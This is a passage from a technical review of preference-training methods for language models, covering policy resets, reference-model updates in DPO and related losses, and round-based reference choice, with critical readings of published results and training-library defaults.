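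For the third experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Besides reward and drift, they measured the alignment tax, which a plot of reward against drift would not show. They describe the chatbot trained with Elastic Reset as more performant and more aligned. The reward came from a reward model, so overoptimization may account for part of the better performance.

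### Averaging, or a return to the start?

A reset might help because averaging the weights cancels out their random movements and leaves the useful ones. It might instead help because the average still contains a good deal of the starting model, so resetting to it undoes real drift.

The decay used in the translation game makes the second explanation puzzling. Each update multiplies the starting model's share of the average by 0.99. If the average is updated at every training step, it reflects roughly the last 100 steps, and after 23,000 steps the starting model's share is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Resetting the average to θ₀ would then make no lasting difference, because θ₀'s share would be negligible again within a thousand steps.

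The answer changes if the average is updated less often. The table below applies the algorithm with η = 0.99 and n = 23,000 to an idealised policy that drifts in a straight line at constant speed. The third column gives the fraction of the first interval's drift that the first reset undoes. The last column gives the greatest distance the policy could reach if training continued indefinitely, as a multiple of the distance it drifts in one interval.

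| Steps between updates of the average | Starting model's share at the reset | Drift undone by the first reset | Greatest distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.4% | no practical limit |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | no practical limit |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 7.2 |
| 500 | 63% | 80% | 1.3 |

So the same decay can describe a method that barely changes the policy or one that constrains it tightly. With an update at every step, the reset takes the policy back about 99 steps, and the policy makes up those steps almost immediately. Averaging could still improve the model at the moment of the reset by removing jitter, but the jitter would return as training resumed. Neither effect seems able to explain an English score that is 6.7 points higher 4,000 updates later.

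A substantial return towards the starting model fits that lasting gain better, and it would require updating the average only about once every hundred steps. This isn't conclusive, because it is inferred from the final scores and real policies don't drift in straight lines. A developer can check by measuring the KL divergence from the starting model just before and just after a reset. The improvement comes from averaging if the divergence barely changes while fluency jumps, and from the return towards the starting model if the divergence drops by a large fraction.

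Anyone adopting the method should choose the decay, the update interval and the reset interval together, because the starting model's share of the average depends on the decay and the number of updates since the last reset. At η = 0.99, that share falls to a half after 69 updates and to a tenth after 229. Copying the decay from a paper into a training library that updates the average on a different schedule therefore gives a different algorithm.

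### Later policy resets

WARP, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, also moves merged policies partway back towards the starting weights. Since Elastic Reset, Noukhovitch has turned to refreshing the reference model, in work with Ackermann and colleagues.

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test on preference optimization. They came to policy resets through research on primacy bias and do not cite Elastic Reset. They aim to train on each batch several times without overfitting. On each pass, the policy generates new responses, moves halfway back towards the starting model, and trains on a mixture of DPO and supervised learning. The current policy then becomes the reference. The method keeps no running average, and by default it pulls back only the output projections, the matrices that carry the result of each attention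 layer back into the rest of the network.

This combines a policy reset with a reference refresh, and the two interact. After the reset, the reference still holds the more heavily trained weights from the end of the previous pass. On pairs those weights had already learned, the policy's margin probably starts out negative, and DPO pushes hardest on pairs with negative margins. The reference therefore helps the policy regain what the reset removed. In RLHF, a reference fixed at the starting model would instead pull the policy in the same direction as the reset.

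Liu and colleagues state the strength of the pullback explicitly, so they could vary it. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, depending on how much of the trained weights each reset kept.

| Share of trained weights kept | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full return) | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.25 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 37.9 |
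| 0.75 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 (no reset) | 41.7 | 36.1 |

A partial reset scored higher than a full reset or no reset, though it beat no reset by less than two points. A full reset erased nearly all the progress on these tests, where the untrained model scored 37.7 and 35.1. Resetting every layer halfway, instead of only the output projections, was about as bad on GSM8K, at 37.8. This is a reason for caution about Elastic Reset, which resets the whole policy, although Liu and colleagues reset far more often and so leave much less time for recovery.

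Liu and colleagues' measurements of drift show the same sawtooth that makes final scores hard to interpret. They tracked how far the Llama model's weights had moved from the starting model. With ordinary DPO, the distance rose and then levelled off at 0.91. With resets, it was 0.82, 0.43, 0.90, 0.51 and 0.91 at successive checkpoints, 40 steps apart. A developer who deployed the final checkpoint from the run with resets would therefore have gained nothing on this measure, although the paper presents resets as a way to keep the distance bounded.

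They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would do as well, a question the translation game left open. On the Llama model, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 lifted DPO's average over six mathematics tests from 26.1 to 27.5, while the reset method reached 28.4. On a Qwen model of the same size, DPO with β = 1 averaged 39.6 and the reset method 39.9. But elsewhere the same paper gives the reset method's average on that Qwen model as 37.95, which would put it behind all three of the stronger penalties. The two figures differ almost entirely because of two small sets of competition problems, where a single answer moves the score by about three points. For the Qwen model, the evidence doesn't show that resets work better than raising β.

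Results across model sizes are just as uneven. Liu and colleagues compared resets with plain DPO on five Qwen3 models. With resets, the average score on GSM8K and MATH rose by at least 12 points for the largest model (14 billion parameters) and by 7.6 for the smallest, but fell slightly at 1.7 billion and by 2.4 points at 8 billion. They did not test PPO or training with checkable answers, where they expect resets to need more careful scheduling because of the value network and the KL penalty.

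## Updating the reference within a DPO run

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model while DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Their method sometimes gave much better chat scores than plain DPO, but the gains varied widely between models, and Ackermann and colleagues later tested it and found almost none. One likely reason is that the reference in DPO only sets how strongly each pair counts at each step.

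### Three losses and two update rules

The paper applies the idea to three training methods, producing TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. TR stands for trust region, an older optimization term for the area around the current position to which an algorithm limits its next step.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same pairs as DPO with a squared loss in place of the logistic one. Write h for log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l), which is how far the policy has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities since the reference. The IPO loss is then

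$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

so training aims for a particular gap, whereas DPO always favours a wider one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. It takes single responses labelled good or bad and pushes the implicit reward of each above or below a baseline, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Separate weights for good and bad responses let a developer make losses count for more than gains, as the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found that they do for people.

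Each method can use hard updates every τ steps or soft updates with mixing weight α after every step. The mixture in a soft update works as a language model because the policy and reference start out identical and stay close enough, whereas mixing the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense.

### What the reference does to the gradient

Let m be the margin, which equals βh. The gradient of the DPO loss is

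$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big],\qquad w=\sigma(-m)$$

The reference appears only in the weight w. A pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. Once its margin reaches 3, its weight is below 0.05 and it has almost no influence. If the policy has become worse at a pair than the reference, the pair's weight is above 0.5. With a fixed reference, training therefore focuses on the pairs that the policy has yet to learn. Refreshing the reference returns every pair's weight to 0.5.

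Gorbatovski and colleagues argue for refreshing the reference based on the curvature (second derivative) of the loss. The curvature has two parts, one proportional to w and the other to w(1 − w), and both vanish as the margin grows. They suspect that this flattening locks in a decline in the probability of preferred responses. A refresh restores w(1 − w) to its maximum of 0.25.

The argument has gaps. A refresh strengthens the push on a pair, but the push is still towards a wider gap between the two log-probabilities, and that gap can widen while both fall. The flattening also looks slight in practice. In the paper's plots for dialogue training at β = 0.05, the average weight stays above 0.43 even under plain DPO. If every pair had that weight, w(1 − w) would still be at 98% of its starting value. Some pairs could have weights near zero despite that average, so the plots don't refute the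 argument, but they are little evidence of flattening. For IPO, by the paper's own account, one of the two parts of the curvature does not fade, and for KTO the paper contains no derivation.

### The toy problem

The direct evidence for the mechanism comes from a tiny recurrent network that chooses among three actions at each step. Gorbatovski and colleagues first train it to imitate three action sequences, then train it for 200 epochs on a single preference between two of them. They repeat this with 100 random seeds and track how much probability the network assigns to the seven sequences outside the pair.

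Under DPO and IPO, some probability shifts to those other sequences. With a soft update at α = 0.6 or a hard update every 8 steps, the preferred sequence gains probability and the other sequences lose it. Under KTO, this shift doesn't occur with or without updates, so the toy problem cannot explain any benefit of TR-KTO.

The toy setting favours refreshing the reference. The network trains on one pair 200 times, with about 25 refreshes, whereas the language models in the paper train on each pair once. The toy label is also always right, so training on it repeatedly does no harm.

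### Counting the same votes again

Real labels conflict. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The expected DPO loss for the pair is

$$-0.75\log\sigma(m)-0.25\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, or m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Since m = βh, a stage trained to its optimum widens the gap between the log-probabilities by ln(3)/β and then stops. At β = 0.05 that is about 22, and the disagreement among annotators is what sets the limit.

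A refresh returns m to zero while the labels stay the same, so the next stage adds another ln(3)/β. After three stages the gap is 3 ln(3)/β. A single stage with the original reference would need 27-to-1 odds in favour of A, or 96% agreement, to reach that gap. Two stages correspond to 90% agreement, and five to 99.6%. The policy therefore ends up as if it had been trained on a nearly unanimous preference, when the actual preference is contested. One run at β/3 has the same optimum, which is the β/k rule with k = 3.

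IPO behaves similarly, but its limit is easier to overshoot. With 75% agreement, each stage adds 1/(4β) to the gap. After two stages the gap is 1/(2β), which a single stage would produce only if the labels were unanimous. A third stage pushes the gap past what any level of agreement could justify.

Short runs end well short of these optima. An average weight of 0.43 corresponds to a margin of roughly 0.3, compared with the optimal margin of 1.10 at 75% agreement. The risk grows with several passes over the data or a high learning rate, because each stage then gets closer to its optimum. In the many datasets with only one label per pair, the 75% describes agreement across similar pairs.

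### A reference less than one step behind

With soft updates, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by only two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6 (η = 0.4) and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8. The policy barely changes in so short a time, so every margin stays near zero and every weight near 0.5. The loss is then close to a straight line,

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[h]$$

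which has no minimum. Almost nothing remains of the constraint towards the starting model. What holds the policy back is the learning rate, its decay and the end of the data. Even β loses most of its meaning, because it only scales the gradient, and the Adam optimizer used in these experiments largely cancels a constant scale.

The experiments don't fully match this approximation. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lower β still made responses less varied, and that α = 0.6 with β = 0.01 led to repeated words. The approximation also implies that α = 0.6 and α = 0.8 should give nearly the same policy. But on summarization, α = 0.6 beat DPO in 46.6% of comparisons and lost 41.2%, while α = 0.8 won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. The approximation leaves out something that makes the method much more sensitive to α than it predicts.

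### Dialogue and summaries

The first experiments used three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The models were trained on either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues or summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 compared each updated-reference model with its ordinary counterpart on 500 test prompts. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points, with α = 0.6 for soft updates and τ = 512 for hard updates.

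| Method and size | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| TR-DPO 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| TR-DPO 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO 2.8B | +8.8 | +13.2 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| TR-IPO 6.9B | +1.2 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| TR-IPO 12B | −1.6 | −0.4 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO 2.8B | +3.0 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
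| TR-KTO 6.9B | −0.4 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| TR-KTO 12B | +3.4 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

Hard updates beat DPO in 15 of 18 comparisons, by 6.2 points on average. Soft updates beat it in 10 of 18, by an average of half a point. In one of the clearer losses, the 6.9-billion-parameter model with soft updates won 40.0% of its summary comparisons against DPO and lost 47.8%.

With 500 comparisons, a ten-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. Of the 36 results, nine gains and two losses exceed their margins. These margins account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Two training runs with identical settings can also differ, and the table doesn't measure by how much.

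The paper's significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. On summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO's hard update won 237 comparisons and lost 210, and Gorbatovski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049. Their test treats the wins and losses as two separate samples of 500, although no comparison can be both a win and a loss. A sign test on the 447 decided comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.11. The best dialogue result, 212 wins to 162 losses, remains significant under the sign test, with a p-value of about 0.006.

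The timing of the refreshes also casts doubt on the gains. Training lasts one epoch in batches of 128, which is about 573 steps for the summaries, so a model with τ = 512 refreshes its reference once, with 61 steps left. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero by the end, as is usual, those steps account for less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run. Yet these runs show the largest gains in the table. A refresh that late could hardly produce a 16-point lead by changing the weights on the last few thousand pairs, so differences between runs may explain much of the lead.

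One TR-KTO result points the same way. With τ = 1,024 on dialogue, the only refresh comes at step 1,024 of about 1,256, so training is identical to plain KTO until then. The resulting model lost 79% of its comparisons with KTO, whereas the model trained with τ = 512 won more than it lost. Either a late refresh can badly damage a KTO run, or results vary between runs far more than the margin of error implies.

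### Chat benchmarks

The main results come from training Llama 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. "Base" models were fine-tuned with supervision on public chat data before preference training, while "Instruct" models started from Meta's own chat model. The reference updates used α = 0.8 or τ = 32.

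| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
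| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues report gains of 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but both figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 gains for the Base model. The best Arena-Hard gains for that model are 5.4 points for DPO and 3.3 for IPO. For the Instruct model, TR-DPO with hard updates scored 32.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly below DPO's 32.6.

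The scores for plain DPO, IPO and KTO come from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, whose set-up this paper copied, so small differences in software or data handling could appear as gains or losses from updating the reference. The chosen α and τ were also the best of those tried for TR-DPO and TR-IPO on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which inflates the results somewhat.

Length may account for part of the Instruct result. TR-DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is about nine points without length control and about three with it, so the TR-DPO models probably wrote longer answers. On Pythia, however, the paper found that TR-DPO models generally wrote shorter answers than DPO models at the same KL divergence.

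Varying the refresh interval provides stronger evidence. The next table gives TR-DPO's lead over DPO for Pythia 2.8B and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score for Llama 3 Base. Brackets show the number of refreshes in each run, calculated from the dataset size.

| τ | Dialogue, Pythia | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 26.4 (29) |
| 32 | – | – | 27.7 (14) |
| 64 | −21.4 (19) | −29.2 (8) | 24.3 (7) |
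| 128 | −0.2 (9) | −13.0 (4) | 21.7 (3) |
| 256 | +6.0 (4) | −2.4 (2) | 20.3 (1) |
| 512 | +7.6 (2) | +5.4 (1) | – |
| 1,024 | +8.2 (1) | – | – |

On Llama 3, the score rises steadily from DPO's 18.2 as the number of refreshes per run increases to 14. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. On Pythia, results instead get much worse as refreshes become more frequent.

Both patterns make sense if refreshing mainly loosens the constraint. Gorbatovski and colleagues had already tuned β for Pythia, so loosening the constraint further would hurt. The borrowed Llama 3 baseline may have been too tightly constrained, so a lower β could have produced some of the same gain. Their comparison across values of β used Pythia, so it cannot show whether a lower β would have helped Llama 3.

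### Quality at the same distance from the start

That comparison is the paper's best evidence that refreshing the reference does more than loosen the constraint. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue at several values of β and measured each policy's KL divergence from the starting model. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 10.

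At low divergence from the starting model, the methods with fixed and updated references scored about the same. At higher divergence, the fixed-reference methods began to decline while the updated-reference methods kept improving and reached a higher peak. Lowering β moved DPO just as far from the starting model, but its quality at that distance was lower than TR-DPO's. The differences are modest, with all the DPO and TR-DPO averages between about 6.3 and 7.1. The ordering was the same when the paper compared policies with equally varied responses.

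In one pair of runs, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 ended equally far from the starting model. TR-DPO gave higher probability than DPO did to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset, which suggests that less probability had moved to text unlike either. The paper concludes that preventing this shift matters more than making rejected responses as improbable as possible.

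In one of its sample conversations, a user asks whether the Red Cross takes your blood pressure when you give blood. The DPO model wrongly answers no, and both TR-DPO models answer yes. But of the two TR-KTO models, the one with hard updates gets it wrong.

These results fit the curvature argument poorly. As the paper notes, lowering β keeps the weights closer to 0.5, just as refreshing the reference does. If a flattening loss caused the decline, DPO at β = 0.01 should have been well protected, but its quality fell. The advantage at equal divergence may be real and have some other cause, such as the different weighting of pairs during training. The paper tests general abilities and jailbreak resistance separately.

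### A test by another group

Ackermann and colleagues included TR-DPO as a baseline in their 2026 study of summarization. They used the same large "gold" reward model to relabel the preference data and to evaluate the results, measured as win rates against reference summaries.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | −0.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | −1.4 |
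| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | +1.8 |

The average difference is 0.3 points. The labels came from a single consistent judge, which was favourable because it left little disagreement for repeated stages to exaggerate. But this group set out to promote a different method, and may have tuned TR-DPO less than it was tuned in the original paper.

Refreshing the reference helped much more in the same study's reinforcement learning runs than in its DPO runs. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that refreshes in reinforcement learning steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward model's scores, and that DPO has no reward model and so no such peaks to avoid. A simpler explanation comes from the gradient. A refresh in reinforcement learning removes a pull towards the old reference while the policy keeps sampling new responses and learning from them, whereas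 a refresh in DPO on a fixed dataset only changes the weights on the same pairs.

A much slower moving average gives similarly small gains. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to DPO, compares a frozen reference with one that averages 99.5% of its old weights with 0.5% of the policy's at each update, and so trails the policy by about 199 updates. With the moving reference, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 62.4% to 62.8%, and the score on open-ended questions rose from 44.7% to 45.1%. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.094 to 0.087 on GSM8K and from 0.102 to 0.096 on the open-ended questions.

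### Settings, software and memory

The published settings are an update interval τ of 512 steps or a mixing weight α of 0.6 for Pythia, and τ = 32 or α = 0.8 for Llama 3. Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable at α = 0.9 and at intervals shorter than 16 steps. The effect of an interval depends on the length of the run, so a developer should calculate how many updates it will produce and how far the learning rate will have decayed by the last one.

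A training library's default settings can differ from the method a paper tested. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents the options in TRL, a widely used library. Reference updating is off by default. When a developer turns it on, TRL replaces the reference every 512 steps with a weighted average of 60% policy and 40% old reference, and the published code does no mixing between those steps. The original paper tested a 60% mixture at every step and a full copy every 512 steps, but not this combination, even though Hugging Face's *Paper Index* presents it as the way to reproduce the paper.

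| Schedule | Mixing weight α | Interval in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Soft update in the paper | 0.6 or 0.8 | 1 |
| Hard update in the paper | 1 | 512 or 32 |
| TRL default | 0.6 | 512 |
| EasyDeL default | 0.9 | 64 |

EasyDeL, another training library, uses the same option names with different defaults, which come close to a hard update every 64 steps. That interval worked well on Llama 3 and badly on Pythia. TRL's default interval is too long for short runs. One epoch of UltraFeedback in batches of 128 takes about 478 steps, so the reference never changes and the developer gets plain DPO without any warning. TRL also has a separate option for updating the reference from a corrected moving average, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* calls BEMA.

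Updating the reference adds little computing time compared with ordinary training that keeps the reference loaded. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured increases of about 3 to 4% for hard updates and 4 to 7% for soft ones. Memory is the bigger problem, because keeping the reference loaded takes 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. Precomputing the reference's log-probabilities would avoid this, but an updated reference depends on policy weights that don't exist until later in training, and TRL does not support combining precomputing with updates.

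With hard updates, the reference equals the policy at each refresh. In principle, a program could pause there, use the policy to calculate log-probabilities for the next τ batches, and store two numbers per pair. Soft updates at every step rule this out because the reference changes with every batch.

TRL's reference updates also don't work with most adapter training, in which a developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. TRL normally gets the reference by switching the adapter off, so there is no separate reference model to update.

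## Choosing the reference between rounds of preference training

Many developers train in separate rounds, often with new preference pairs for each. Before each round, they choose the policy's starting weights and the reference model, and the two can differ.

| Second round | Policy starts as | Reference | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second epoch of ordinary DPO | Last round's model | Starting model | Same |
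| Stepwise DPO (sDPO) | Last round's model | Last round's model | New |
| Pre-DPO | Starting model | Last round's model | Same |
| DPO with an outside reference | Starting model | Another, usually stronger model | Any |

DPO's exact optimum depends on the reference, β and the preferences, but not on where the policy starts. Given the same pairs, the setups in the second and third rows would therefore have the same optimum, and any difference in results would come from the path taken during training or from stopping before reaching the optimum.

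### One pair under different references

Write Δ for a model's log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability of the rejected one. The weight on a pair in the DPO gradient is then

$$w=\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_\theta)\big)$$

so a pair counts for more when the reference separates the two responses better than the policy does.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pair that the reference ranks wrongly. With β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3, the reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one. Training has brought the policy to Δ_θ = −1, where the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. The table extends this example to other references.

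| Reference | Δ_ref | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −3 | 0.12 |
| Copy of the current policy | −1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier model that learned the pair | 2 | 0.95 |
| Earlier model that got worse at the pair | −4 | 0.05 |

With the starting model as the reference, the pair has lost most of its influence while the policy still ranks it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. The reference also affects where training ends. If 75% of annotators prefer the first response, DPO's optimum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above the reference, at Δ_θ = −1.90, where the second response is still 6.7 times as probable as the first.

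### Stepwise DPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, advance the reference as they move through the data:

1. Measure how often the starting model ranks the pairs in each dataset correctly, and sort the datasets from easiest to hardest.
2. Run DPO on the easiest dataset, with the starting model as both policy and reference.
3. Copy the result into both, and run DPO on the next dataset.
4. Repeat until the data runs out.

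They trained a fine-tuned SOLAR model with 10.7 billion parameters on about 12,000 preference pairs from OpenOrca, then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. The average below covers four multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic knowledge).

| Training | Average | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.51 | 58.80 | 65.95 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 | 67.90 | 66.00 |
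| sDPO, easy to hard | 74.31 | 72.45 | 65.39 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 | 65.96 |

With a random split, sDPO did no better than plain DPO, even though it still updated the reference between rounds. The order of the datasets therefore seems to matter more than the new reference. Kim and colleagues didn't test the same order with a fixed reference, so the order might have worked just as well without the updates. TruthfulQA also accounts for about 70% of the gain over DPO. On tests where the model writes its own answers, sDPO scored 68.8 to DPO's 61.0 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, but was barely higher on MT-Bench, a chat test, at 7.43 to 7.35.

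Kim and colleagues argue that the reference's Δ acts as a floor for the policy's, because DPO pushes the policy's Δ above it. In their experiment, the first round raised the average Δ on the UltraFeedback pairs from −38.6 to −25.1 before the model had trained on any of those pairs. But raising Δ does not necessarily improve the quality of the model's responses. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the share of pairs that a Mistral model ranked correctly from 60.5% to 70.4%, but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.25 to 12.36.

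### Pre-DPO

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, use the first round to produce a reference and then discard its progress:

1. Train the starting model on the preference data with DPO or with SimPO, a method that needs no reference and compares average log-probabilities per token.
2. Freeze the result as the "guiding reference".
3. Return the policy to the starting model.
4. Train it with DPO on the same data, using the guiding reference.

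Unlike in ordinary DPO, the weights vary across pairs from the first step. Pairs the model learned in the first round get more weight, and pairs it failed to learn or got worse on get less. According to Pan and colleagues, this directs training towards pairs the model can learn.

They tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with Arena-Hard scores in brackets.

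| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guided by DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guided by SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 (10.6) | 12.5 (11.9) | 13.1 (11.7) | 18.1 (14.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 (30.6) | 39.3 (34.7) | 33.8 (28.1) | 35.0 (30.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 24.8 (33.1) | 27.4 (32.6) | 34.7 (38.1) | 37.2 (41.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 (62.9) | 53.3 (68.8) | 51.7 (62.4) | 54.6 (64.5) |

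Longer training doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gains on the Llama models. Two epochs of DPO with the original reference used as much compute as Pre-DPO but scored lower, at 11.0 on Base and 35.2 on Instruct. A second round that used the new reference but continued from the trained policy would show whether returning to the starting model helps, but this comparison is missing.

The gains don't seem to come from a looser constraint either. On Qwen Base, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.2 for the second round of Pre-DPO. The reciprocals of β add across rounds, so the combined β is about 0.0049 and the exact target hardly moves. On Llama Instruct, however, both values were 0.05, so the combined β is 0.025, half the first-round value.

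Another experiment shows roughly how large the noise is. Pan and colleagues randomly split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on each.

| Pairs used for training | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide trained on the same half | Pre-DPO, guide trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

The Pre-DPO paper concludes that a guiding reference model works better on pairs it has already seen. The margins behind this conclusion are 1.0 and 0.3 points, whereas plain DPO's scores differed by 2.3 points between two random halves of one dataset. That difference is almost as large as Pre-DPO's average gain of 2.5 points in the main experiments. However, Pre-DPO scored higher in all eight AlpacaEval 2 comparisons there, which is unlikely by chance alone.

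Kim and colleagues warn against using references that have already seen the data. After their second round, the model's average Δ on its own training pairs had risen to 84.4, which they read as overfitting. If this model guided a policy that restarted at an average Δ of −38.6, a pair with these average values would have a weight above 0.9999 at β = 0.1. If most pairs were like this, they would count almost equally, and the weights would no longer separate good pairs from bad. At β = 0.01, the weight would be 0.77, so weights could still vary between pairs. A developer can check for this problem before training by plotting the starting weights.

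Kim and colleagues also considered restarting the policy in each round but rejected the idea, partly because the loss began much higher. However, a high initial loss is normal when the policy starts out less trained than its reference. At β = 0.1, the gap between −38.6 and −25.1 alone raises the loss on a pair from 0.69 to about 1.58.

### Stronger references and stronger penalties

Liu, Liu and Cohan compared references for two seven-billion-parameter models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained on UltraFeedback at several values of β. The table shows the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination, with the reference's own score in brackets.

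| Policy | Reference | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Itself (7.57) | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral | Its own DPO-trained version (16.24) | 1.0 | 16.75 |
| Mistral | Mistral Instruct v0.2 (20.55) | 1.0 | 20.25 |
| Mistral | Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40) | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | Itself (8.50) | 0.02 | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral Instruct v0.2 (20.55) | 1.0 | 7.85 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40) | 1.0 | 11.17 |

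When the reference was the starting model, the best β was well below the 0.1 used in earlier recipes for these models. At an even lower β of 0.005, Tulu's output degenerated. The end-of-response token lost more probability than any other common token, and it lost more as β fell, so responses grew longer.

A large β holds the policy back when the reference is the model that a developer wants to improve, but pulls the policy towards the reference when the reference is a better model. With Mistral Instruct v0.2 as the reference and β = 10, the policy scored 18.74, although at that β a 75% preference raises the optimal log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses only 0.11 above the reference's. The policy must therefore have learned mostly from the reference's probabilities and very little from the labels. It never outperformed the reference, so a developer free to deploy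 Mistral Instruct v0.2 could have done so without this training.

The reference with the highest score didn't always help most. Liu, Liu and Cohan attribute this to compatibility, since the two Mistral models share a base model and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. The Tulu 2 part of that explanation is weak, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different vocabularies and the gain for Tulu 2 was only 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues got similar results with two Mistral-based policies. In both cases, a reference already trained with DPO and the same size as the policy beat a 70-billion-parameter one, by 2.3 and 0.8 points on their four-test average.

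The second row of the table uses essentially the same method as Pre-DPO, which Pan and colleagues published nine months later. The resulting model scored half a point higher than the model from one round of DPO at β = 1, but lower at the other four values of β. These results support the method less strongly than Pan and colleagues' own.

### Ignoring a wrong reference

Better references still rank many pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on UltraFeedback for a Llama 3 model trained with SimPO and found that it was negative for about 45% of pairs. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). In the worked pair, this sets the reference's gap to zero and raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. It doesn't affect pairs that the reference ranks correctly.

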